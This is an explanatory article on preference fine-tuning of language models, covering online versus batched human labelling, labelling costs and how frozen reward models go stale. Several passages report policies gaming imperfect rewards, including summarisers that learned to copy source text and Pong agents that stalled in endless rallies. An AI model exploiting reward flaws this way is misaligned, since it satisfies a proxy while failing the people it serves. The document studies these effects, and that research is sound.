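# Offline and online preference fine-tuning of language models: why feedback is batched and what that costs

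## What can be fresh or old in preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually supervised training on example answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to define as a rule, such as whether a summary captures the point of an article. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

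Judgments take time and money to collect, and the model keeps changing while it learns from them. A team can collect them continuously during training, in a few large rounds, or all at once before training starts. Researchers often call continuous collection "online" and collection before training "offline". They also use these words for a separate choice about whether the model generates new responses during training or trains only on stored ones. A team can make the two choices independently, and the evidence for each comes from different experiments.

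### The standard pipeline

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Researchers call this distribution the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, a term from reinforcement learning. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference fine-tuning. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, and training changes only the policy.

The team first draws a prompt from a collection and samples several responses from the policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on the method, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sampled four responses per prompt for tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful style or summarising a Reddit post. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic showed crowdworkers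 two replies from a chat assistant at every turn of a conversation.

People then pick the best of four responses, and each pick is a preference label. Ziegler and colleagues asked for comparisons because they had first tried absolute scores and found that people could not give fine-grained numbers consistently. They offered four options rather than two because a labeller who has already read a long prompt can judge two more responses with little extra effort. The labels are still noisy. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other on the best response only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

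Nobody can ask a person about every response that the policy will generate in training, so the next step replaces the person with a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives as follows. Suppose each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

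$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Now write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$. The formula becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

which is the logistic function, written $\sigma$, of the difference between the two scores.

Two responses with equal scores should each win half the time. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only the difference matters: adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. (For this reason Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's responses.)

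To build the reward model, engineers typically take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number. They then adjust it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the response that the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one that the labeller rejected. If the chosen response leads by two points, this loss is about 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly larger. With four options the same idea gives the chosen response $y_b$ a probability of $e^{r(x,y_b)} / \sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}$, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two. The labels pin down score differences only for responses in the dataset. For every other response the score is an extrapolation.

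The last step changes the policy. Its objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

that is, the average score of the policy's own responses minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two distributions match. A response that the policy now produces twenty times as often as the reference model did contributes $\log 20 \approx 3$, and so costs about $3\beta$ in reward. One purpose of the penalty, as Ziegler and colleagues explain, is to keep the policy within the range of responses where the reward model's scores are valid.

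The objective has an exact solution, though in practice training only approaches it:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy depends strongly on $\beta$. If the reference model produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by one point, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ produces the higher-scoring one $e \approx 2.7$ times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

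Most of the early papers optimised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The updated policy then generates the next batch. Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop over 2 million responses, in batches of 512 for summarisation, or nearly 4,000 batches. Their largest set of human labels contained 60,000. Responses are therefore sampled both for people to judge and, in far larger numbers, for the reward model to score. Much of the confusion about "online" comes from conflating these two uses of sampling.

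### Three questions about age

The responses used in a policy update, the human preference labels behind it, and the last refit of the reward model can date from very different times.

The sampled responses are the first thing that can be fresh or old. In the PPO loop just described, they come from the current policy or one only a few updates old, so they count as fresh. At the other extreme, every response comes from a dataset that existed before training began. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explores the range between these extremes by using one copy of the model to generate responses and another to train, with the generating copy receiving the new weights every $s$ steps. At $s = 1$, training is fully online in that paper's sense, and larger values make it "semi-online". Changing $s$ affects only the sampling and adds no human labels.

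Labels are fresh when people have judged responses from the current or a recent policy. The date of the judgment is a poor guide to freshness, because a team could pay people this week to compare responses that an abandoned model generated a year ago. Those labels would be new but wouldn't cover what the current policy produces. In their survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) regard collecting live feedback on responses from other sources as feasible but uncommon.

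The date of the last refit matters separately because, in a pipeline with a reward model, a label has no effect on training until the reward model is fitted to it. Labels can accumulate for weeks while the policy trains against scores from the old reward model. Refitting on the same labels may change the reward model somewhat, but it adds no new human judgments.

Fresh samples take computing time, whereas fresh labels take fresh samples plus people or another model to judge them. A team that wants to economise will therefore tend to keep using fresh samples but limit how many fresh labels it collects.

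### One label budget, four pipelines

Suppose a team has a budget for 60,000 preference labels, the most used in the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, and will generate 2 million training responses wherever the method allows. Each label in those experiments was a choice among four responses, so it carries more information than one pairwise comparison, but the timing works the same way.

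Under continuous labelling, people judge the policy's responses while it trains. Ziegler and colleagues fixed in advance how many labels they wanted before the policy generated its $n$-th training response:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right).$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start, $N$ the total budget and $N_\pi$ the 2 million responses. If the team starts with, say, 10,000 labels, it needs 47,500 by the halfway point and collects the remaining 12,500 over the second half. Training pauses whenever the labellers fall behind. The team fits the reward model once before training and 19 more times during it, at evenly spaced label counts, starting afresh each time on all the labels collected so far.

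Labels come in quickly at first and slowly later, so the reward model is refit more often early in the run. On this schedule, the first refit comes after roughly 50,000 responses, and about the last 450,000 responses are scored by a reward model that no longer changes. Even in the pipeline with the freshest labels, the reward model lags the policy, and the lag, counted in responses, grows over the run.

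Batched labelling divides the same budget into rounds. With three rounds of 20,000 labels, people first judge responses from the reference model. The team fits a reward model to those labels, then freezes it and trains the policy against it for the rest of the phase. People then judge 20,000 responses from the trained policy, the team refits the reward model on all 40,000 labels, and the cycle repeats. In the final phase, a third of the labels are for responses from the policy as it stood when the phase began, and the rest are for responses from the reference model and the policy after the first phase. Ziegler and colleagues proposed batched labelling as a middle ground after running continuous labelling, mainly because it simplified the software and quality control.

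Bai and colleagues did something close to this. They gave crowdworkers newly trained policies roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness. They added these to 96,000 earlier comparisons, which came from a model without RLHF and from one that generated several candidates and kept the highest-scoring, so fewer than a fifth of the helpfulness labels came from the weekly rounds. They also used several snapshots at once, because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a policy's responses, which makes the data repetitive.

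The third pipeline collects all its labels before training. People judge 60,000 sets of responses from the reference model, and the team fits the reward model once. That frozen model then scores the 2 million responses the policy generates during training. The samples in the last batch are as fresh as in the continuous pipeline, but the labels and the reward model date from before the first update. This is the schedule above with $N_0 = N$. A team that uses a published dataset may start with data even further from its policy, because a different model may have generated the responses that people judged.

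This pattern can also occur without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without needing a separate reward model. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an iterative version in which a team fits a preference model once to stored pairs, then alternates between generating new responses and using that model to select the preferred ones. Each round produces new comparisons, but they all derive from the original human labels.

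Fixed-dataset training also removes the second sampling step, so nothing the policy generates enters its own training. The policy trains directly on the 60,000 comparisons, usually with DPO or a related method, and may pass over them more than once. Even after it has moved far from the reference model, it still trains on responses it may now rarely produce. The question about the last refit does not apply, because there is no separate reward model.

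### What authors mean by "online"

The third of these pipelines, reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model, is called both "offline" and "online". Ziegler and colleagues call it "offline" because all the labels are for samples from the original model, even though the policy generates fresh samples throughout training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, calls a method "online" when the responses come from the current policy. Its online method adds no human labels. Instead, a preference model trained on the same comparisons that the offline method uses picks the winner among the fresh responses. Both methods then minimise the same loss, IPO, which is related to DPO's. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of sampling, but it cannot show what new human judgments would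 add.

Later papers differ on whether to call RLHF offline or online. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) classifies methods by how the reward model gets its data. It lists OpenAI's InstructGPT paper as "offline", along with the paper by Bai and colleagues, although the latter devotes a section to what it calls iterated online RLHF. The label has some basis, since most of the experiments by Bai and colleagues used the static part of their data. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the original RLHF "online" because it trains on samples from the current policy, and contrasts it with DPO. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses both words for one pipeline, in which teams train the reward model offline and it then supplies feedback in the online phase.

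Theoretical work tends to use "online" more strictly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online RLHF as a loop in which the current policy answers a new prompt twice, a preference oracle (an idealised judge) picks the better answer, and the learner refits the reward on all the data collected so far. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses the same setup for its online case, with one observation per round. Taken literally, a budget of 60,000 labels would require 60,000 refits, whereas Ziegler and colleagues carried out 20 fits. Theorems about this loop therefore describe a limiting case that practical systems only approximate.

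Bai and colleagues acknowledge that "online" conventionally means training the same model iteratively, whereas they trained a new one in each iteration. They refreshed the labels and the reward model weekly, but did not carry over the policy's weights.

Gao and colleagues write that discussions of online and offline preference learning "lack a unified definition". They call learning online if feedback arrives in real time, which leaves open what counts as feedback. If a reward model's score counts, RLHF with a frozen reward model is online. They take that view in their survey for simplicity, but note that other researchers reject it, arguing that a static model cannot keep representing the environment, which here means the people whose preferences it stands in for. Both views have some merit. The score responds to what the policy has just generated, so a bad new behaviour can lose reward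 as soon as it appears. But this happens only if the old labels generalise to that behaviour, since no person has judged the new outputs.

A later survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe the source of the responses. It follows general reinforcement learning in using "online" and "offline" to describe whether fresh interaction continues during training. This distinction helps, but whether training with a frozen reward model is online still depends on whether scoring by that model counts as interaction. It seems safer to state the three ages than to use a single word.

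| Pipeline | Responses in the policy's updates | Preference labels | Reward model | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous labelling | From the current policy | Throughout training, on the current policy's responses | Many refits during training | "Online" (Ziegler and colleagues) |
| Batched labelling | From the current policy | In rounds, on responses from recent policies | One refit per round, frozen in between | "Batched" (Ziegler and colleagues); "iterated online" (Bai and colleagues) |
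| Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model | From the current policy | Once, before training | One fit, before training | "Offline" (Ziegler and colleagues; *SharedRep-RLHF*); "online" (Gao and colleagues; *Explicit Preference Optimization*) |
| Iterative DPO with a frozen preference model | From a recent policy, new in each round | Once, before training | One fit, before training | "Iterative" (*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*) |
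| Fixed-dataset training | From storage, often from the reference model or another model | Once, before training | None | "Offline" (Tang and colleagues; Gao and colleagues) |

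## Why human labels are collected in batches

Continuous labelling gives the reward model fresher labels than any other pipeline in the table above, and Ziegler and colleagues thought they needed it to get their best summaries. They still advised against it because the system was hard to build and harder to debug, and bad labels reached the reward model before anyone could catch them.

### Keeping labellers and training in step

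The label schedule in the previous section sets how many labels the team must hold before the policy generates its next response. Write $t$ for the fraction of training completed. Of the labels still to come when training starts, the share due by $t$ is

$$1 - (1 - t)^2,$$

which is 44% a quarter of the way through, 75% at the midpoint and 94% at the three-quarter mark, whatever the size of the initial set. One advantage of front-loading is that every refit uses all the labels so far, so an early label influences more of the training than a late one.

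The required pace of labeling slows considerably over the run. In the earlier example, which starts with 10,000 of its 60,000 labels, the team first needs one new label for every 20 responses, or about 26 for each batch of 512. By the midpoint it needs half as many per batch. The last 1,000 labels are spread over the last 283,000 responses.

Training pauses when labels run short, and the system keeps a queue of questions for the labellers. It sends more whenever the total sent so far is less than the number of labels currently due plus 1,000.

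The queue adds a delay on top of the lag between refits. If the labellers only just keep pace with the schedule, a question sent at the start of training comes back labelled about 20,000 responses later, and one sent at the midpoint about 40,000 responses later. So even here, the newest labels are for responses from a slightly older policy.

Ziegler and colleagues used some of their labels for measurement. At a constant rate, they sent out questions that mixed two responses from the reference model with two from the current policy, which gave them a running estimate of how often people preferred the current policy. They also added these labels to the training set. To measure how much labellers agreed, they had five people answer each of 5% of the questions. Their label counts include these repeats, so 60,000 labels would cover only about 50,000 distinct questions.

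### What went wrong

The first complaint was that data gathering, reward model training and policy training ran interleaved in one distributed system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. The second was that the method was hard to research, because it was difficult to adjust one component while the others kept changing. The team would switch briefly to offline work, such as running the reward model on its own, fix the problem, go back online, and repeat this when the next problem appeared.

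Quality control was the most persistent problem. Scale AI, the data-labelling company that supplied the labellers, first taught the task to a small trusted group. When several of them agreed on the best response to a question, Scale made that question a test item. It hid these items among the real questions and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

The test items all used responses from the reference model. At the start of training the real questions did too, so nobody could tell them apart. As the policy changed, its responses began to look different, so an attentive freelancer could in principle have spotted the tests. A vendor with a week between rounds has time to write new test items with responses from the latest policy, but there is much less opportunity to do this in a live run.

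The need to return labels quickly made quality control even harder. Scale evaluated its workers while their labels were already coming in, so by the time it identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues report that drops in quality often went unnoticed until after a training run had finished, sometimes well after.

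The labels were considerably worse than the researchers' own. Two authors picked the same response out of four about 60% of the time, while authors and hired labellers did so 38% to 46% of the time. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for agreement between authors and labellers, and this range covers both.

Poor quality control let the summarisation policies trained on 60,000 labels learn to copy. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The labellers even preferred the results to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy without mentioning copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is also quick, so a labeller who mostly checks for copying can get through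 more questions. The researchers concede that they failed to detect and penalise the copying because online collection had made quality control harder.

It's unclear how much of this batching would have fixed, since the instructions would have had the same gap. Even the offline experiments used the fast-turnaround labelling process, because the team had expected online collection to be crucial, so none of the experiments tested slower, more careful labelling by itself. Batching does let someone read a sample of the labels before they affect anything, and a reader would probably notice a habit as blatant as copying.

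One incident suggests an advantage of collecting labels during training. A code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally produce gibberish. The same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed fluent while it optimised for negative sentiment. The instructions had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon produced only such text, even from innocuous prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a run, much as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. This safeguard works only if people are reading current responses, so a team that labels in batches loses it during the training phase unless someone checks samples anyway.

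### The move to batches

Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches instead, which gives labellers far more time to answer and lets engineers work on the reward model alone when something breaks. The reward model can still be trained from scratch on all the labels collected so far, because human labels are expensive and their total number will stay small. The paper also cites earlier dialogue research by Li and colleagues (2016), who reached similar conclusions after finding in simulation that online and batched training performed about equally well.

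OpenAI adopted the proposal the following year. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining on everything collected so far. (Confusingly, they describe this as moving "entirely to the offline setting", although later batches did include responses from newly trained policies.)

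The rounds were less regular than proposed. Stiennon and colleagues trained four successive generations of reward model, on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 labels, so the second generation added some 31,000 labels and the third only about 5,000. Each batch mixed responses from several sources, including supervised models, policies trained with reinforcement learning, and the best of many samples as ranked by a reward model. The team say they had no systematic plan for choosing among these sources and picked whatever seemed best at the time. Batches made this possible because adding a new source of responses didn't require changing a live training system.

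The researchers used the extra time to work with the labellers. New recruits went through paid training, in which they labelled a shared set of examples. For some examples, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Recruits who fell below a minimum for speed or agreement did not continue. The rest could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours, and the researchers occasionally held video calls to discuss disagreements. Between 10% and 20% of the questions each labeller answered came from a common pool, so the researchers could compare labellers.

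Agreement improved markedly in 2020. On a subset of comparisons between two summaries, labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers matched each other 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because guessing gives 50% agreement with two options and 25% with four. The gap within each project is more informative. In 2019 the hired labellers agreed with the researchers much less than the researchers agreed among themselves, but in 2020 that gap had gone. Batching probably helped, but the team introduced the closer supervision at the same time, and the results don't separate the two effects.

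Anthropic's experience suggests that collecting labels in batches is not enough to ensure high agreement. Bai and colleagues also collected labels in rounds, but they didn't screen workers for agreement. They chose workers by spot-checking their writing, on the theory that people who write well and hold interesting conversations will also judge well. Agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers averaged about 63%, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with similar work.

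Labellers' standards can also shift over a long project. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in an early version that asked for ratings from 1 to 10, where scores drifted as people got used to the changing policy. Stiennon and colleagues checked for it by repeating one kind of comparison in most batches, between summaries from a fixed supervised model and summaries by the original Reddit posters. Neither source changed, so any shift in the win rate would have come from the labellers. The win rate stayed roughly constant. This check is easy to run between rounds. A continuous system could run it too, but the labels would already be in use when the drift showed up.

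### What a label costs in money and time

Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs around a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. At those prices, 60,000 labels would cost from $60,000 to $600,000. Ziegler and colleagues note that a team must also pay for test answers to find good workers and throw away the data of those who fail, which can easily cost more than the labels needed for a short training run.

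Reading time is harder to estimate. Stiennon and colleagues say only that their training set took thousands of labeller hours. Each thousand hours, spread over the 64,832 comparisons they released, comes to about 55 seconds per comparison, so "thousands" implies at least roughly two minutes each. The team deliberately used some of this time to have labellers write down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. The team saved time by usually collecting one label per comparison. Taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but would have tripled the work.

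Comparisons also get harder as the policy improves. Labellers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 85%, when the best labellers compared a supervised model's summary with a human one, to about 65%, when the least proficient compared two samples from the same trained policy. A continuous system sends people fresh pairs from the current policy, so it tends to need quick answers on the comparisons they judge least reliably.

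A company that buys labels from a vendor faces a much longer delay before any reading begins. The two must first agree on detailed instructions. In the typical smaller contract that Lambert describes, worth about $500,000, labels then arrive weekly for six weeks. The early deliveries are largely for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model, though a team doing this for the first time may not get that far.

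Vendors book labellers much as AI laboratories book computing time, so labelling naturally happens in batches. Projects in high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding have to be scheduled weeks ahead. A team whose policy won't be ready in time often can't postpone, and Lambert describes teams that pay for comparisons of responses from models they no longer have confidence in. A team that misses its slot can end up with labels that are already out of date.

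### A worked comparison of waiting time

Suppose that a team wants 60,000 labels and trains a policy of the size that Stiennon and colleagues used for their largest runs. Theirs had 6.7 billion parameters, generated one million responses in batches of 256 and needed about 320 GPU-days, meaning the work that one graphics processor does in 320 days. The other figures here are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic:

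- The team has 64 processors, so the policy would train in five days without interruptions.
- A comparison takes three minutes.
- There are 25 labellers, each working eight hours a day, in shifts that spread the labels evenly over day and night. Together they produce 4,000 labels a day.
- A processor costs $2 an hour, and refitting the reward model takes no time.

Under continuous labelling, the team spends two and a half days collecting 10,000 labels before training starts. It then follows the schedule of Ziegler and colleagues for the remaining 50,000. Training at full speed from the first batch would require 20,000 labels a day, but the team gets 4,000. The labellers therefore limit the pace until training is 80% complete, by which point the schedule requires 48,000 of the 50,000 labels. Collecting those takes 12 days, whereas the processors could have done that part of the training in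 four. The final fifth runs at full speed and takes one day.

The processors are thus idle for eight of the 13 days. This idle time is split into about 3,100 pauses, the longest around seven minutes, which makes it very difficult to give the processors other work.

With batched labelling, people provide 20,000 labels in each of three rounds, and each round takes five days. The five days of computing are split equally among three training phases. The project takes longer, but the team can release the processors while people label.

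| | Continuous | Three batches |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling before training starts | 2.5 days | 5 days |
| Policy training, excluding waits | 5 days | 5 days |
| Waiting for labels after training starts | 8 days, in about 3,100 pauses | 10 days, in two blocks |
| Total time | 15.5 days | 20 days |
| Processor time lost if the machines stay reserved | 512 GPU-days | 640 GPU-days |
| Processor time lost if other work can fill long gaps | 512 GPU-days | None |

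So batching does not reduce the total waiting, and in this example increases it, but it groups the waiting into blocks long enough to use for other work. A team with nothing else to run on its processors would leave them idle for longer by batching. Most large developers presumably have plenty of other work to run, and Bai and colleagues did most of their experiments on the labels they already had while the weekly rounds were still going on.

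The cost of idle time depends on the number of processors. At the assumed price, 512 lost GPU-days cost about $25,000, less than half of what the labels would cost at a dollar each, so idle time is a weak argument against continuous labelling at that scale. With 640 processors, uninterrupted training would take only half a day, but the labellers would still need about 12 and a half days. The idle time would then cost about $370,000, and the run would finish only slightly sooner than with fewer processors.

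Hiring enough labellers to avoid all pauses would be difficult because the number needed falls quickly during training. With 64 processors, the team would need 125 labellers at the start, 63 at the midpoint and 13 when training is 90% complete, all within five days. A vendor that plans its workforce weeks ahead would probably struggle to provide this. A flatter schedule would lower the peak but provide fewer labels early on.

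Labellers can also have to wait for the model. Some of Anthropic's labellers chatted with a system that generated several candidate replies, most often 16, and showed only the one that scored highest. Bai and colleagues raised the pay for this work after crowdworkers pointed out that the slower replies were holding them up.

### How often developers run a new round

Some published accounts give the interval between new policies, and others give the number of rounds. A vendor's delivery dates show only when labels arrive.

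| Project | Reported schedule |
|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (OpenAI, 2019) | Continuous, with 19 refits of the reward model after the first; up to 60,000 labels |
| Stiennon and colleagues (OpenAI, 2020) | Large batches, with four generations of reward model; about 64,700 labels by the last |
| Bai and colleagues (Anthropic, 2022) | New policies roughly every week for about five weeks; 22,000 comparisons, or some 4,400 a week |
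| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023), as Lambert reports | 14 stages of data collection |
| Typical smaller vendor contract, according to Lambert | Weekly deliveries for six weeks, about $500,000 in total |

Anthropic's one-week interval is the clearest published figure here, and it is longer than the entire five-day training run in the example above. At Anthropic's pace of 4,400 comparisons a week, the 50,000 labels that the continuous system needed after training began would take more than 11 weeks to collect. A larger workforce could go faster, since about 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of Anthropic's data.

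A team that receives labels every week doesn't necessarily retrain its models every week. It may wait until several deliveries provide enough data to justify a new reward model, or keep collecting labels on the same policy because the next one isn't ready. An outsider would need to know when the team retrained its models and which version of the policy produced each response to tell how fresh the labels were.

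Developers keep much of this secret for the newest models. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his book, calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. Companies treat it as a competitive advantage, and the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not publicly known. No open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Weekly rounds are a documented practice from 2022 and a common delivery schedule among vendors, but we can only guess whether today's leading models get fresh human labels that often.

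## How a reward model goes stale as the policy changes

Between rounds of labelling, the policy changes but the reward model stays frozen, so the reward model scores responses that are less and less like the ones it was trained on. The difference is small at first, but by the next round the policy may mostly be writing responses of a kind that rarely appears in the labelled data.

### The error that matters for training

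Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score and $r^*(x,y)$ the score that would reproduce people's choices. Only score differences matter, so suppose that for each prompt the two have the same average over the old responses. The squared error on one response is

$$e(x,y) = \big(r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)^2 .$$

Write $\mu(y \mid x)$ for the distribution that the labelled responses came from, which in the simplest case is the reference model. There are two averages to compare, the error on the old responses and the error on the policy's:

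$$E_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \mu}\,[e(x,y)], \qquad E_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\,[e(x,y)].$$

Fitting the reward model keeps $E_{\text{old}}$, its error on the old data, small, and testing it on held-out old comparisons measures only that error. But the policy's training depends on $E_{\text{now}}$, the reward model's error on the current policy's responses. Staleness is the mismatch between $\mu$, which produced the old responses, and the current policy $\pi$. It does harm to the extent that $E_{\text{now}}$ exceeds $E_{\text{old}}$.

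A short calculation limits how far apart the two can be. For a single prompt, multiply and divide each term by $\mu$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, e(x,y) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, e(x,y) \;\le\; W \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, e(x,y),$$

where $W$ is the largest value of the ratio $\pi/\mu$ over all prompts and responses. Averaging over prompts gives $E_{\text{now}} \le W E_{\text{old}}$. The first step needs $\mu$ to give some probability to everything the policy can produce. Language models satisfy this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, because their output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero. But a probability can be tiny, and then $W$ can be enormous.

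A system can select responses without any training by drawing $n$ of them from $\mu$ and keeping the one with the highest score. No response can then become more than $n$ times as likely as before, so keeping the best of 16 raises the average error at most sixteenfold. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and a response that $\mu$ produced once in a million samples can in principle become a million times as common.

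Suppose one type of response makes up 1% of the labelled data, and the reward model's scores are off by two points on that type and by a tenth of a point on everything else. After some training, that type makes up 40% of the policy's responses, but the mix of responses within each type is unchanged.

| Response type | Share of old data | Share of policy's responses | Ratio | Squared error | Contribution to $E_{\text{old}}$ | Contribution to $E_{\text{now}}$ |
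|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare type | 1% | 40% | 40 | 4 | 0.040 | 1.600 |
| Everything else | 99% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Total | | | | | 0.050 | 1.606 |

The average error has risen about 32-fold, although the reward model has not changed and still performs as well as before on held-out old comparisons. The bound allows up to a 40-fold increase, and it is nearly tight here because the error is concentrated where the ratio is largest. If the error had been 0.05 on every response, the same shift in the policy would have left the average error unchanged.

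In practice the ratio tends to be large where the reward model overrates responses, because training shifts the policy toward high scores. For the rare type to go from 1% to 40% of responses, its odds must grow by a factor of 66. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes that change for a score advantage of only 0.42 points. If the type is no better than the rest and the reward model overrates it by two points, the optimal policy produces almost nothing else. If the reward model instead underrates the type by two points, $E_{\text{old}}$ is the same, but the policy avoids the type and $E_{\text{now}}$ falls to about 0.01. If people would have liked those responses, no measurement on the policy's own output will reveal the loss.

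More labels of the old kind would help only up to a point. Of 60,000 pairwise comparisons drawn from $\mu$, about 1,200 would include a response of the rare type and only six would compare two such responses, so a larger dataset would certainly improve the scores for that type. Ackermann and colleagues argue that some of the problem would remain even with unlimited data. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, fitting it to old responses minimizes its error on those responses, but not necessarily on new ones. They show this in a toy problem with a bumpy two-dimensional reward surface and a reward model with four hidden units. The model ranks points well where the initial policy samples, but its accuracy drops quickly as the policy moves, and the true reward improves for a while and then gets worse. Large reward models are far more flexible, so it's hard to know how much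 of the staleness in real systems comes from this limitation and how much from too little data.

### Experiments with frozen reward models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the earliest clear demonstration, using Atari games and simulated robots. The researchers trained agents on comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They normally collected the first comparisons on clips from an untrained agent (500 of the 5,500 in the Atari games, a quarter of the 700 in the robotics tasks) and spread the rest over training. In one ablation, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning.

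The agents trained this way did poorly. On Pong, a table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few points won. Those clips would have been enough for the reward model to learn that missing is bad, but would have given it little evidence about winning.

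Labeller error can't be the cause, because in these ablations a program labelled the clips and always chose the one with the higher true reward. The Atari runs with early labels used 5,000 labels rather than 5,500, but that difference seems too small to matter. A bigger concern is that the result may not fully carry over to language models. These agents began by acting at random, whereas a language model can already write decent answers before preference fine-tuning, so its responses need to change much less. In their main Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. The later OpenAI summarisation projects kept every label.

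Bai and colleagues split their static dataset in half and fitted a separate preference model to each half. They then trained language model policies against one preference model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher average scores than the other, and the gap widened. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

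A reward model is calibrated if its score gaps match human preferences, so that a response with a two-point lead, for example, wins 88% of human comparisons. A model can be well calibrated on the old data as a whole but badly calibrated among its highest-scoring responses, where it has few examples. Anthropic's static data seem to have had few high-quality responses, since Bai and colleagues report that the weekly rounds added more of them. Training a policy to maximise the score makes it produce more of these high-scoring responses. Multiplying all the scores by a constant, a common way to fix poor calibration, would not help, because it leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged.

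The twin experiment probably understates the problem. Both models learned from the same kind of responses and the same pool of labellers, so they are equally out of date. Their scores diverge only where errors come from the particular half of the data each was trained on. If both overrate long answers, that shared error will never make their scores diverge.

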